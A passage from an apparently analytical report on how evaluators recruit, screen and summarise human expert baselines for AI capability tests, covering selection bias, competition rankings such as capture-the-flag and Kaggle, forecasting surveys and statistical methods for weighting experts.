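METR is less confident about recent changes in the speed of progress, because a shorter period contains fewer doublings and an error of the same size distorts the trend more. It acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have only estimated times, so it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Its defence also doesn't help an evaluator decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because that depends on the level of performance, not the trend. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. If the human times near that length were five times too long, the horizon would be about 58 minutes. METR's margin of error, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, doesn't account for this possibility, because METR calculated it by varying the tasks and the AI's attempts while keeping the human times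 fixed.

### Conferences and direct approaches to authors

Evaluators can meet specialists their colleagues don't know at conferences. They first search the programme for talks and posters about the techniques in the test. They then visit each presenter, explain the project, and ask which procedures that person has carried out. Soon afterwards, they send the terms to anyone interested. Posters are especially useful because the presenter has often done the experiments.

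SecureBio recruited virologists in person at the 43rd annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. It also recruited many participants by email, but had found it difficult to fit enough background about the project into a cold email that people would want to read. At the meeting, it talked to dozens of virologists, which drew a lot of interest and more participants. Conversation probably works better for this kind of test because a stranger's email about viruses, AI and misuse can easily look suspicious, and scientists can ask questions more easily in person.

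To recruit at a conference, the evaluator has to pay for registration, travel and several days' work by someone who knows enough virology to talk with attendees about their work. An evaluator who misses an annual meeting may have to wait a year for the next one. Recruiting this way also misses many technicians, because laboratories seldom send them, and industrial scientists who can't discuss their work. The people most willing to stop and talk about an outside project may be more sociable or less busy than their colleagues, and neither trait has an obvious connection with skill at the bench.

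Scientists who have published papers are easier to approach at any time of year. The evaluator searches for recent papers that use the technique, finds out who performed it, and writes to that person. The address on a paper often belongs to the head of the laboratory, not the person who did the experiments. Some journals state what each author did, which helps to identify the right person. Otherwise the evaluator can ask the head to forward the message, though the head may then choose the laboratory's best member or whoever has the most free time.

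Email invitations are easy to send, but an evaluator may need many of them. In Amazon's attack-planning study, only about one in thirteen invitees became a usable participant. At that rate, recruiting 12 baseliners would take about 160 invitations, and experts with demanding jobs may well accept less often than students. Searching for authors also misses people who don't publish, such as many in industry and nearly everyone in secret defence work.

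One advantage of searching for authors over using the other channels is that the evaluator has a list of everyone they invited. When colleagues pass a message around or an agency posts an advert, nobody knows how many qualified people saw it and ignored it.

### How refusals bias the average

The reasons people decline are often related to their skill. The best specialists tend to have the least spare time and the highest earnings elsewhere. AI laboratories may also forbid outside work of this kind by their engineers, whom METR expects to be faster than its contractors. Someone who assesses weapons for a government may not even be able to explain why they are declining.

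Survey statistics provides a simple formula for the effect on the average score. Let *y* be the score a person would get and *p* the probability that the person takes part. People with a higher *p* are more likely to be in the sample, so its expected average is approximately the average of *p* × *y* across the whole field, divided by the average of *p*. The average of a product equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. After dividing by the average of *p* and subtracting the field's true average, only one term remains:

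bias = Cov(*p*, *y*) / average of *p*

The bias is negative if skilled people are less likely to take part, positive if they are more likely, and zero if skill and participation are unrelated.

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, a fifth are strong specialists who would score 60, and they join at a rate of 2%. The other four-fifths would score 30 and join at a rate of 10%. The field's true average score is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36.

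Four strong specialists and 80 others join. Their average score is (4 × 60 + 80 × 30) / 84 = 31.4, which is 4.6 points below the field's average of 36. The formula also gives a bias of −0.384 / 0.084 = −4.6, where −0.384 is the covariance and 0.084 is the average participation rate. A model that scores 34 would beat this expert baseline even though it is worse than the field's average.

The table shows what happens to the same field at other participation rates.

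| Way of recruiting | Strong specialists who join | Others who join | Average score of the sample | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract work that pays strong specialists too little | 2% | 10% | 31.4 | −4.6 |
| The same, with twice as many recruits | 4% | 20% | 31.4 | −4.6 |
| Equal rates for everyone | 10% | 10% | 36.0 | 0 |
| Referrals among leading specialists | 10% | 2% | 46.7 | +10.7 |

A higher response rate improves the baseline only if it narrows the gap between the people who join and the people who don't. Doubling the number of recruits doesn't help, because it doubles both the covariance and the average participation rate, leaving their ratio unchanged. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend extra money on persuading reluctant specialists, such as by paying them more or splitting the test into short sessions, rather than on recruiting more of the people who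 join readily.

Recruiting through leading specialists causes the opposite error, which is larger in this example. A model that scores 40 is better than the average expert but would fall well short of this sample's baseline of 46.7. That shortfall is falsely reassuring if the reference population is typical professionals. If it is leading specialists, the right comparison is the strong group's average of 60, and even this sample's baseline is too low.

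### Several channels and a record of refusals

Using more than one channel is the easiest remedy, because different channels tend to miss different people. If the evaluator in the example ran the contract and referral schemes separately, each reaching the whole field, and combined the recruits, the sample would contain 24 strong specialists and 96 others, with an average of exactly 36. The errors cancel only because the participation rates in the two schemes mirror each other, and rates in real channels won't match so neatly. Two channels can also share a bias, as when an agency and an evaluator's staff both recruit graduates of the same few universities.

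Evaluators should record how they found each baseliner and compare scores by channel. If the two channels averaged 31.4 and 46.7, as in the example, the combined average would depend on how many recruits came from each. With small groups, evaluators can detect only large differences. If scores within each channel have a standard deviation of 15 points and each channel supplies ten people, the two averages have to differ by about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A smaller difference doesn't prove that the channels are equivalent.

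The formula also shows why evaluators should record refusals. For each invitation, the evaluator can note the channel, the person's current job and recent practical work, whether they replied, and any reason they gave for declining. The record might show that 10% of junior scientists accepted but only 2% of those who run difficult procedures every week. An agency can supply similar counts if the contract requires them. McCaslin and colleagues already ask companies to describe how they recruited their human baseline, and these counts would make that description much more informative.

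If evaluators know how large each group is in the whole field, they can weight the scores to match. Giving the strong specialists in the example a fifth of the weight would restore the average to 36, although that fifth would depend on only four people. But nobody knows before the test who is strong, so evaluators have to weight by something they can observe. Recent practical work is again a better choice than a title or years of experience.

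Some people who decline a day-long test might answer three questions for a good fee. If they do much better on those questions than the regular baseliners did, the baseline is probably too low. This check misses anyone who also refuses the short version, but it costs little and gives the evaluator some evidence about the people who declined.

These corrections don't work for people who can't take part. If secrecy rules keep every current weapons specialist out of the sample, there are no scores to give more weight to. The same is true of an AI company's own researchers when an outside group runs the test, even though Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to those researchers. The evaluator then has to persuade the missing experts' employer to run the baseline internally, or limit the claim to the experts who were free to take part.

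## Recruiting by competition results and track records

An evaluator who finds experts through an agency or a colleague has to judge their skill from a CV, a recommendation or a short trial. In some fields, such as hacking, machine learning and debating, competitions also publish their results. An evaluator can use these rankings both to find experts and to decide who qualifies, inviting the top performers without asking about their degrees or jobs. Titles and years of experience are weak evidence of skill, so a measured record seems better, provided the contest measures roughly what the test measures.

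### Debate champions, canvassers and tournament winners

Persuasion has no obvious qualification, which makes track records an especially attractive way to choose experts. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. People recruited online rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

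The researchers chose debaters because earlier work had found that fact-heavy arguments were effective at changing views on policy. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which ten issues the study would use, had three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research.

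The 19 professional canvassers qualified through their work at a British fundraising firm, and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, while the debaters earned £30 an hour plus a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues created a third kind of expert by running a four-round tournament in which 1,154 ordinary online workers tried to persuade strangers in the same chat format. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main study, and 87 took part.

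| Persuaders | Number | Practice in the chat format | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 5 conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | About 25 conversations | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
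| Professional canvassers | 19 | None | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI beat every group, and no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes only from the study they took part in, so that row doesn't add up to the same total as the others.

The differences between the expert groups are much less certain. The debaters did best, but the margins of error for debaters, canvassers and tournament winners all overlap. The tournament winners were online workers with a few weeks of tournament experience, and they did about as well as the professional canvassers. Canvassing could teach little, or the canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they normally work face to face and were the only expert group with no practice in the chat format.

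The tournament winners' advantage over random workers may also come partly from the tournament itself. Within each group, individuals differed little in persuasiveness, with a pooled standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the random workers varied by that much, even perfectly selecting the best tenth would have raised the average by only about 1.2 points, but the actual gap was 2.5 points. Practice, higher pay and cash prizes are the most likely explanations for the rest. Practice seems to stop helping fairly soon, though. Two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them improved the debaters by only one point, which could be chance.

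Speed mattered more. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with the coached group. The unrestricted comparison is the right one for a threat model of mass influence campaigns by text, since someone running a real campaign would have no reason to slow the AI down. The result is less informative about face-to-face negotiation.

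In a final experiment, which was closer to the canvassers' usual work, 18 people from the firm Appco UK tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. However, the fundraising total is for the whole firm, so it doesn't show how good these 18 people were.

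All these figures describe attitudes and choices immediately after a conversation. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points.

A debate championship is also only indirect evidence of skill at changing strangers' minds in private chats, though it is direct evidence of skill at competitive debate. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between 20 experienced debaters and Llama 3.1, an older model. Independent raters picked the winners, and the model won 51.2% of the debates and came sixth out of 21.

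### Capture-the-flag and bug-bounty rankings

In a capture-the-flag contest, each challenge hides a piece of text, the flag, which entrants can reach only by exploiting a security weakness. A team's rank depends on how many points it earns before time runs out, and faster teams usually win ties.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report on two such contests that admitted AI agents, organised by Palisade Research, a non-profit, and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. In the first, four AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges but finished 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd, because only speed separated them. Rank can also depend on when it is checked. CAI, the leading agent, finished 20th but, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), ranked sixth overall during the three hours before its operators paused it.

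The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger, with 8,129 human teams. The best AI agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th. Petrov and Volkov conclude from this that it outperformed 90% of humans. But 4,135 of the registered teams solved nothing, and many of them may never have tried. Among the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge, 859th place is only in the top 22%. The teams also averaged just over two players each, so the agent's rank doesn't show how it compares with an individual.

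Team rankings also make recruiting harder. A top team may have one excellent cryptographer and three people who mostly helped with other challenges. An evaluator who invites "a member of a top-ten team" could get any of the four, and should ask which challenges that person solved.

Petrov and Volkov acknowledge that the entrants ranged from casual players to professional competitors. They measured expertise by leaderboard position, and the AI's time horizon on these challenges stayed on the order of an hour whether they counted a larger or smaller share of the top teams as experts. That check is useful, but it compares better competitors with worse ones, and none of the groups represents working security staff.

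Some of the fastest human teams in the first contest said they were fast because long experience of competitions had made the standard techniques familiar. A penetration tester may rarely need those techniques. Testers also have to work without knowing whether a weakness exists, avoid damaging the client's systems, and explain their findings afterwards, which contestants usually don't have to do.

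Bug-bounty rankings come closer to real work because they reward finding flaws that nobody planted. Companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their products and pay for valid reports, and the platforms that handle the reports rank the people who submit them, usually as individuals. But the rankings don't record the hours spent on fruitless searches, and someone who reports many simple flaws may outrank a specialist who spends six months on a serious one.

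### Kaggle medals

*MLE-bench* (2024), an OpenAI test of machine-learning engineering, took its human comparison from past competitions instead of hiring baseliners. It consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where entrants build models to make predictions from a dataset. The AI agent submits its own predictions and earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned one on the contest's final leaderboard. The main result is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

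Kaggle ranks teams, though a team may be one person. Its medal thresholds depend on how many teams entered. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% of a contest with fewer than 250 teams, but in the top 10% of a contest with 1,000 or more. Kaggle intends this adjustment to make medals represent similar achievements across contests, but it can't account for differences in who entered.

When OpenAI published the test, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, so an agent that won a medal in every contest would match a record that few people hold. But most people never enter 75 competitions, so the small number of people with that record reflects persistence as well as skill.

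Scores have risen a great deal since 2024, though the published figures are hard to compare. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, or six medals in seven contests that its developers selected from the easier part of the test. *Praxist* (2026) reports results for all 75 contests but avoids comparing them with the public MLE-bench leaderboard, because entries there follow different rules for running and averaging attempts.

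*The FM Agent* (2025) goes further and suggests, based on its agent's medals, that the agent can exceed most human machine-learning researchers in specific complex tasks. The medals don't support that comparison, because Kaggle is open to students and hobbyists, and many researchers never enter. Its contests also start after someone has chosen the problem, gathered the data and decided how to measure success, which takes up much of a researcher's time. The human entrants used the tools available at the time, while a recent AI model may have learned from winning solutions published afterwards.

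### Forecasters beside biologists

Some experts advise on risk instead of taking a test, and their relevant record is how often their past predictions were right. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has repeatedly surveyed them alongside specialists.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked experts and superforecasters how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the participants. The 46 experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium, biosecurity workshops and think tanks. 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported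 expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The 22 superforecasters had done well in tournaments about geopolitics rather than biosecurity.

The two groups gave similar answers. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's virology test. Most participants in both groups expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025, so most of the credentialed experts and most of the forecasters with strong track records had greatly underestimated AI progress.

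Parry, Williams and colleagues found a clearer difference in a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked people to predict the result of an uplift study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The table shows the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete all three main tasks.

| Group | People | Internet only | Internet and AI |
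|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were much closer on both figures but hardly better at predicting how much the AI would help. Their median forecast was 8 percentage points higher with AI access than without it, and the virologists' was 10 points higher, but the study found no significant difference. In relative terms the virologists did slightly better, since they expected AI access to raise success by a third, while the superforecasters expected success to double.

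The virologists' main mistake was therefore misjudging beginners. People who have grown cells for years may no longer remember how easily a first attempt fails. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the trial, offers some support for this explanation because the tasks proved considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot tests had suggested.

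Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Other results also make it hard to say that forecasters are simply better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. But on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%.

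A plausible reason is that tournaments about world affairs reward people for expecting little to change. On those 38 questions, neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The same expectation would lead to serious errors in a field where capabilities double within months. An evaluator who surveys people about where to set a danger threshold should probably include both groups and publish their answers separately. A forecasting record is irrelevant when recruiting people for a troubleshooting test.

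### Who gets into a ranking

Contests rank only the people who enter, so a percentile can be almost meaningless outside the contest. In Cyber Apocalypse, roughly 4,000 teams solved at least one challenge. Suppose a similar contest has 4,000 individual entrants and its ranking measures professional skill perfectly. Skill in the profession follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. Skill among the entrants follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, but its average may be different. The skill needed to finish in the top 400 then depends on the entrants' average.

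| Entrants' average skill | Skill needed for the contest's top 10% | Share of the profession with that skill |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (mostly students and hobbyists) | 52.8 | 39% |
| 50 (like the profession) | 62.8 | 10% |
| 60 (mostly keen specialists) | 72.8 | 1% |

In the first row, a person who barely finishes in the top tenth is a little better than the average professional. In the last row, the same finish would put the person among the best in a hundred.

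Rankings that build up over several years have a further bias, because people who do badly tend to stop entering. Those who remain are partly the most skilled and partly those with time to spare, and they have had the most practice in the format. A baseline from this group may be well above ordinary professionals' scores, but some of the difference would disappear if the evaluator changed the format.

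Luck matters most when the record is a single result. Let *r* be the share of the variation in contest scores that comes from lasting skill, with the rest due to chance. The best guess for an entrant's next score is then:

average + *r* × (score − average)

If the average score is 50 and half the variation in scores is luck, someone who scored 80 should expect about 65 next time. An evaluator who uses the 80 from the leaderboard as the expert baseline sets it 15 points too high, and a dangerous model could score below it. It is safer to use the ranking only to choose people and then have them take the test. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with tournament winners, whose 7.2 points came from new conversations.

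AI agents also benefit from luck when their developers enter many versions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared 12 combinations of model and software with the ten best human teams in a contest. Two of the combinations would have come third and fifth. A fair comparison would either count all 12 or let each human team keep its best of several attempts.

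### Whether to rely on a ranking

The main advantages of rankings are low cost and openness. Anyone can check a public result, and a self-taught hacker has the same chance of appearing there as a professor. Palisade obtained human results from hundreds of teams for a prize pool of $7,500, far less than METR spent on baselines for its software tasks. The savings disappear if no suitable contest exists. The persuasion study needed 9,475 conversations to find its 87 tournament winners before the main experiment began.

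The main objection is that a contest may measure a different skill from the one being tested, and this objection is much stronger in some fields than in others. A person who wins at persuading strangers by text has shown the exact ability that a test of text persuasion needs. A capture-the-flag champion has shown part of what an attacker needs. There is no comparable contest for troubleshooting a failed virus culture, so a record of recent laboratory work is better evidence of that skill than any ranking.

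Even where a good contest exists, an evaluator who wants a baseline that represents a profession should recruit some people who do the work daily and have never competed. If they score about as well as the ranked entrants, recruiting through the contest is a reasonable shortcut. If they score much worse, the evaluator needs to find out whether they lack skill or just aren't used to the format, for instance by letting both groups practice on similar problems for a few hours before the test.

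## Testing the recruits and choosing whose scores count

An expert baseline may not include everyone the evaluator recruited, even if they all have suitable records. Some may fail a screening test. Others give up during the real test, and the evaluator may leave out their attempts. The evaluator then has to turn the remaining scores into a single number, and using the average rather than the best attempt can lead to the opposite conclusion about a model.

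### Screening before the test

A screening test helps remove people who don't belong to the reference population, such as an applicant who exaggerated their laboratory experience. ByteDance screened the specialists who wrote tasks for *Xpertbench* more strictly, rejecting inadequate trial work or returning it for revision, and excluding people whose quality was inconsistent. That makes sense for question writers, whose work should be as good as possible, but it would make baseliners less representative of their profession, because ordinary professionals are sometimes inconsistent.

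A hard screening test changes whom the baseline represents. Suppose virologists would average 40% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the evaluator admits only the better half of applicants. The top half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the baseline rises by about:

0.8 × 15 × (correlation between the screening test and the real test)

If the screening questions closely resemble the real ones, the correlation between screening and test scores might be 0.7, and the baseline rises to about 48%. If they only check general competence, the correlation might be 0.2, and the baseline rises to about 42%. A model that scores 45% would fall below the first baseline but above the second. An evaluator who screens with questions like those on the test therefore partly sets the baseline by setting the pass mark. The people who pass have also practised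 on that kind of question. If baseliners need practice with the format, it is better to give it to everyone and ignore the practice scores.

A screening test is safer if nearly anyone who does the work could pass it. The evaluator could ask applicants to explain the controls for a procedure they say they use, and set the pass mark before anybody takes the test. A difficult test is appropriate when the baseliners are meant to represent leading specialists, but even then its questions should differ from those in the evaluation.

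METR's shortest software tasks take seconds, and for these it screened the tasks instead of the people. Its staff wrote 71 tasks and dropped the five that more than one baseliner failed. Kwa and colleagues report that 236 of 249 attempts (95%) succeeded. Some of that success rate comes from the filter, which removes tasks that are simply hard as well as faulty ones.

### Checking whether a person's judgments are consistent

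Screening graders is harder, because often nobody knows the right answers. For example, nobody knows the true probability that an attack plan would succeed. The psychologists Weiss and Shanteau proposed a measure for such cases in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They reasoned that an expert should give different judgments of different cases and similar judgments when the same case comes up again. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides the first property by the second:

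CWS = variance of a person's judgments across different cases / variance of that person's repeated judgments of the same case

To calculate it, the evaluator has each person judge a range of cases at least twice. The numerator is the variance across cases of the person's average ratings, multiplied by the number of repeats. The denominator is the variance between repeats of the same case, averaged over the cases. In this invented example, two graders rate the feasibility of three plans twice each, from 0 to 10.

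| Grader | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Variance across plans | Variance between repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 9 | 18.2 | 0.33 | 54.5 |
| Second | 4, 7 | 5, 3 | 8, 5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The second grader's ratings vary as much between two readings of the same plan as between different plans, so they contain almost no information about the plans.

In their own two studies, Weiss and Shanteau found that the index separated experts from non-experts. In simulated air traffic control, the index fell when controllers had more planes to handle and rose with training. Later experiments tested it more strictly, using tasks with known answers. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic under time pressure, rankings by the index and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46. Among 12 experienced golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68, even though the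 index was calculated only from how far each ball travelled, without using the target's position. The index evidently reflects some real skill, but it would rank many people in the wrong order.

Ranking the golfers by how close they came to the group's average worked better, with a correlation of 0.89. That method assumes the group is right on average, which is fair for experienced golfers but doubtful for people judging attacks that have never happened.

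A grader can also be consistently wrong. One who rates plans by length would get a high CWS score. In Amazon's attack-planning study, the technical and security panels could both have scored highly while disagreeing more than sevenfold about the likelihood of mass casualties from the biological plans. A high score therefore doesn't show that a grader is right, though a low score is a good reason to doubt one. The evaluator also has to disguise the repeats, perhaps by changing names and the order of paragraphs, because graders who recognise a plan may repeat their earlier rating from memory.

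### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a more demanding check, called the Classical Model, for experts who estimate quantities. It has four steps:

1. The analyst finds calibration questions, which come from the experts' field and have answers that the experts don't know but the analyst does or soon will.
2. For each calibration question and each question of real interest, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
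3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, meaning how well the true values fit the stated probabilities, and informativeness, meaning how narrow the ranges are.
4. The analyst combines the two scores into a weight for each expert, which can be zero, and uses the weights to merge the experts' answers to the questions of real interest.

If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, they should contain about nine of the true values on ten calibration questions. If they contain only five, the expert is probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would get that few or fewer only about once in 600 tests. Informativeness also matters, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving very wide ranges.

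*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reported that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the method were statistically accurate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. All of them had passed a credentials check before joining a panel, so credentials were a poor guide to statistical accuracy.

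To check whether some of these failures were bad luck, Cooke and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If the real experts also differed only by chance, their average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled results in only two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The differences between experts were therefore mostly real, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance could explain them in about a fifth of the panels.

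The case for weighting experts by their scores is weaker than the case for testing them. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted answers scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of 49 studies, but the improvement came from narrower ranges, and statistical accuracy fell slightly.

Much of the improvement in single best estimates came from asking experts for ranges. Averaging their middle estimates gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those from merging their ranges with performance weights. Merging the ranges with equal weights removed most of that excess, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533,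 but merging their ranges gave an answer close to 200 with either equal or performance weights.

Weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%. An evaluator with few calibration questions should be reluctant to rely on one top scorer. Cooke has an interest in his own method, but the data are public, so others can check them.

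The method suits people who estimate risks, such as the 14 external experts whom OpenAI surveyed about a threshold for Astra. Before its results were published, the trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks would have supplied good calibration questions. The virologists' overly optimistic forecasts would have been a reason to give less weight to their estimates of what beginners can do, but not to doubt their own laboratory work.

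Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Someone has to find suitable questions, usually with a specialist's help, and interview the experts or supervise them as a group. For a small survey, an evaluator could reasonably ask a dozen calibration questions, combine the experts' answers with equal weights, and use the scores only to judge how far to trust the panel.

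### Turning several scores into one

Baseliners get ordinary scores on a troubleshooting test, and the evaluator has to choose how to summarise them. Suppose five people score 20%, 30%, 35%, 45% and 70%. The last two rows assume that each person's chance of success is the same on every question and independent of the others'.

| Summary | Baseline | Result for a model that scores 42% |
|---|---|---|
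| Median | 35% | Ahead |
| Average | 40% | Ahead |
| 80th percentile | 50% | Behind |
| Best person | 70% | Behind |
| Answer given by a majority | 30% | Ahead |
| Best attempt on each question | 94% | Far behind |

The median and the average both represent a typical expert, but one exceptional person raised the average here by 7.5 points. For completion times, METR uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times and so limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better than the ordinary average.

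A consensus baseline represents a team whose members vote. If five people each independently have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority will be right 68% of the time, but this falls to 32% if each has a 40% chance. The team may still do well on such difficult questions if it accepts the most common answer without requiring a majority, because wrong answers are often scattered. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, the consensus beat an expert at the 80th percentile. But if most of the team shares a misconception, they will outvote a member who knows the right answer.

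Taking the best attempt on each question gives an extremely high baseline on a pass-or-fail test, because only one expert has to succeed. In practice the baseline would be lower than 94%, since everyone tends to fail the hard questions. This method is a good way to check that people can solve the questions, but it greatly overstates what any one expert could do.

### The best attempt in TasteVal

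A best-attempt baseline is more informative when scores are continuous. Jaffe and Sherburn used this kind of baseline in TasteVal, published in October 2026, which tests how well people and AI models design experiments. Its eight unpublished tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The participant decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, so programming skill doesn't decide the result. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised AI chip.

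The 24 experts all had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, when they knew only the outline of the problem, each spent 4–16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and wrote a short review. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts, and three on average, attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

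Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing the experts and the model need to reach the same score. If the experts need 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.30 over its runs, with a 95% interval of 1.15–4.37. Its lead in final scores was much smaller. It averaged 1.14 on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.0 also had multipliers above 1, but their intervals included 1, so they may be no better than the experts.

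The comparison favours the people in one respect, because it sets the best human attempt against the average of up to six model runs per task. This advantage grows with the number of people who attempted each task. The better of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations, so the better of two is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The same kind of calculation gives the figures for three and five attempts. The last column applies these figures to hypothetical experts who average 50 points with a standard deviation of 20.

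| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 67 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 73 |

The experts are equally skilled in every row, and only the number of attempts raises the baseline. If an evaluator finds five people for one task and two for another, beating the experts will therefore look harder for the model on the first task.

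A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for Opus 5.5. If three experts attempted every task and one standard deviation in their efficiency were a factor of two, the best of the three would be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert, and Opus 5.5 would be about four times as efficient. With five experts per task, its multiplier would fall from 2.3 to about 1.8 and the interval would start at about 0.9, so the model would no longer be clearly ahead. The factor of two is a guess, but Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance and warn that the multiplier depends on the baseliners' skill.

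Jaffe and Sherburn calculated their interval by varying the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the experts' results fixed, so it doesn't include luck in recruitment. On the same assumptions, recruiting another 24 equally skilled people could easily move the multiplier by 20% in either direction. They also compare the newest models with the experts only indirectly. They compare these models with Opus 5.0, then convert the result using models that can be compared with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. An error in the conversion would shift the results of all the newest models together.

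More attempts would have been expensive. Human runs averaged $9,123 each, including pay at $119 an hour, so the 24 runs cost about $219,000. Runs by Opus 5.5 averaged $282 each, so a company could run the model 32 times for the price of one expert's attempt and keep the best result. A comparison with equal budgets would probably favour the model even more.

The best attempt is a sensible baseline for claiming that a model has overtaken strong researchers, because it partly compensates for experts who had a bad week or misunderstood the task. For a claim about typical researchers, the median attempt would be better. Evaluators should have the same number of people attempt every task, and should decide whether to use the best or median attempt before they see the scores.

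### Timing only the successful attempts

For its main set of software tasks, METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, which left 286 of about 460 attempts. Kwa and colleagues say that estimating how the chance of success grows with time would take many more attempts at each task. They also say that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as a lack of expertise, boredom or the incentives in METR's pay scheme.

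Leaving out failures is reasonable if they have nothing to do with the task's length. But people who run out of time on a long task are mostly the slower ones, so the remaining times come from the faster ones. Suppose everyone works until they finish or reach eight hours, and someone one standard deviation slower than typical takes twice as long. The table shows the length METR's method would assign to tasks of different true lengths.

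| Time a typical person would need | Share who finish within 8 hours | Length based on successes only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 84% | 3.3 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 16% | 5.6 hours |

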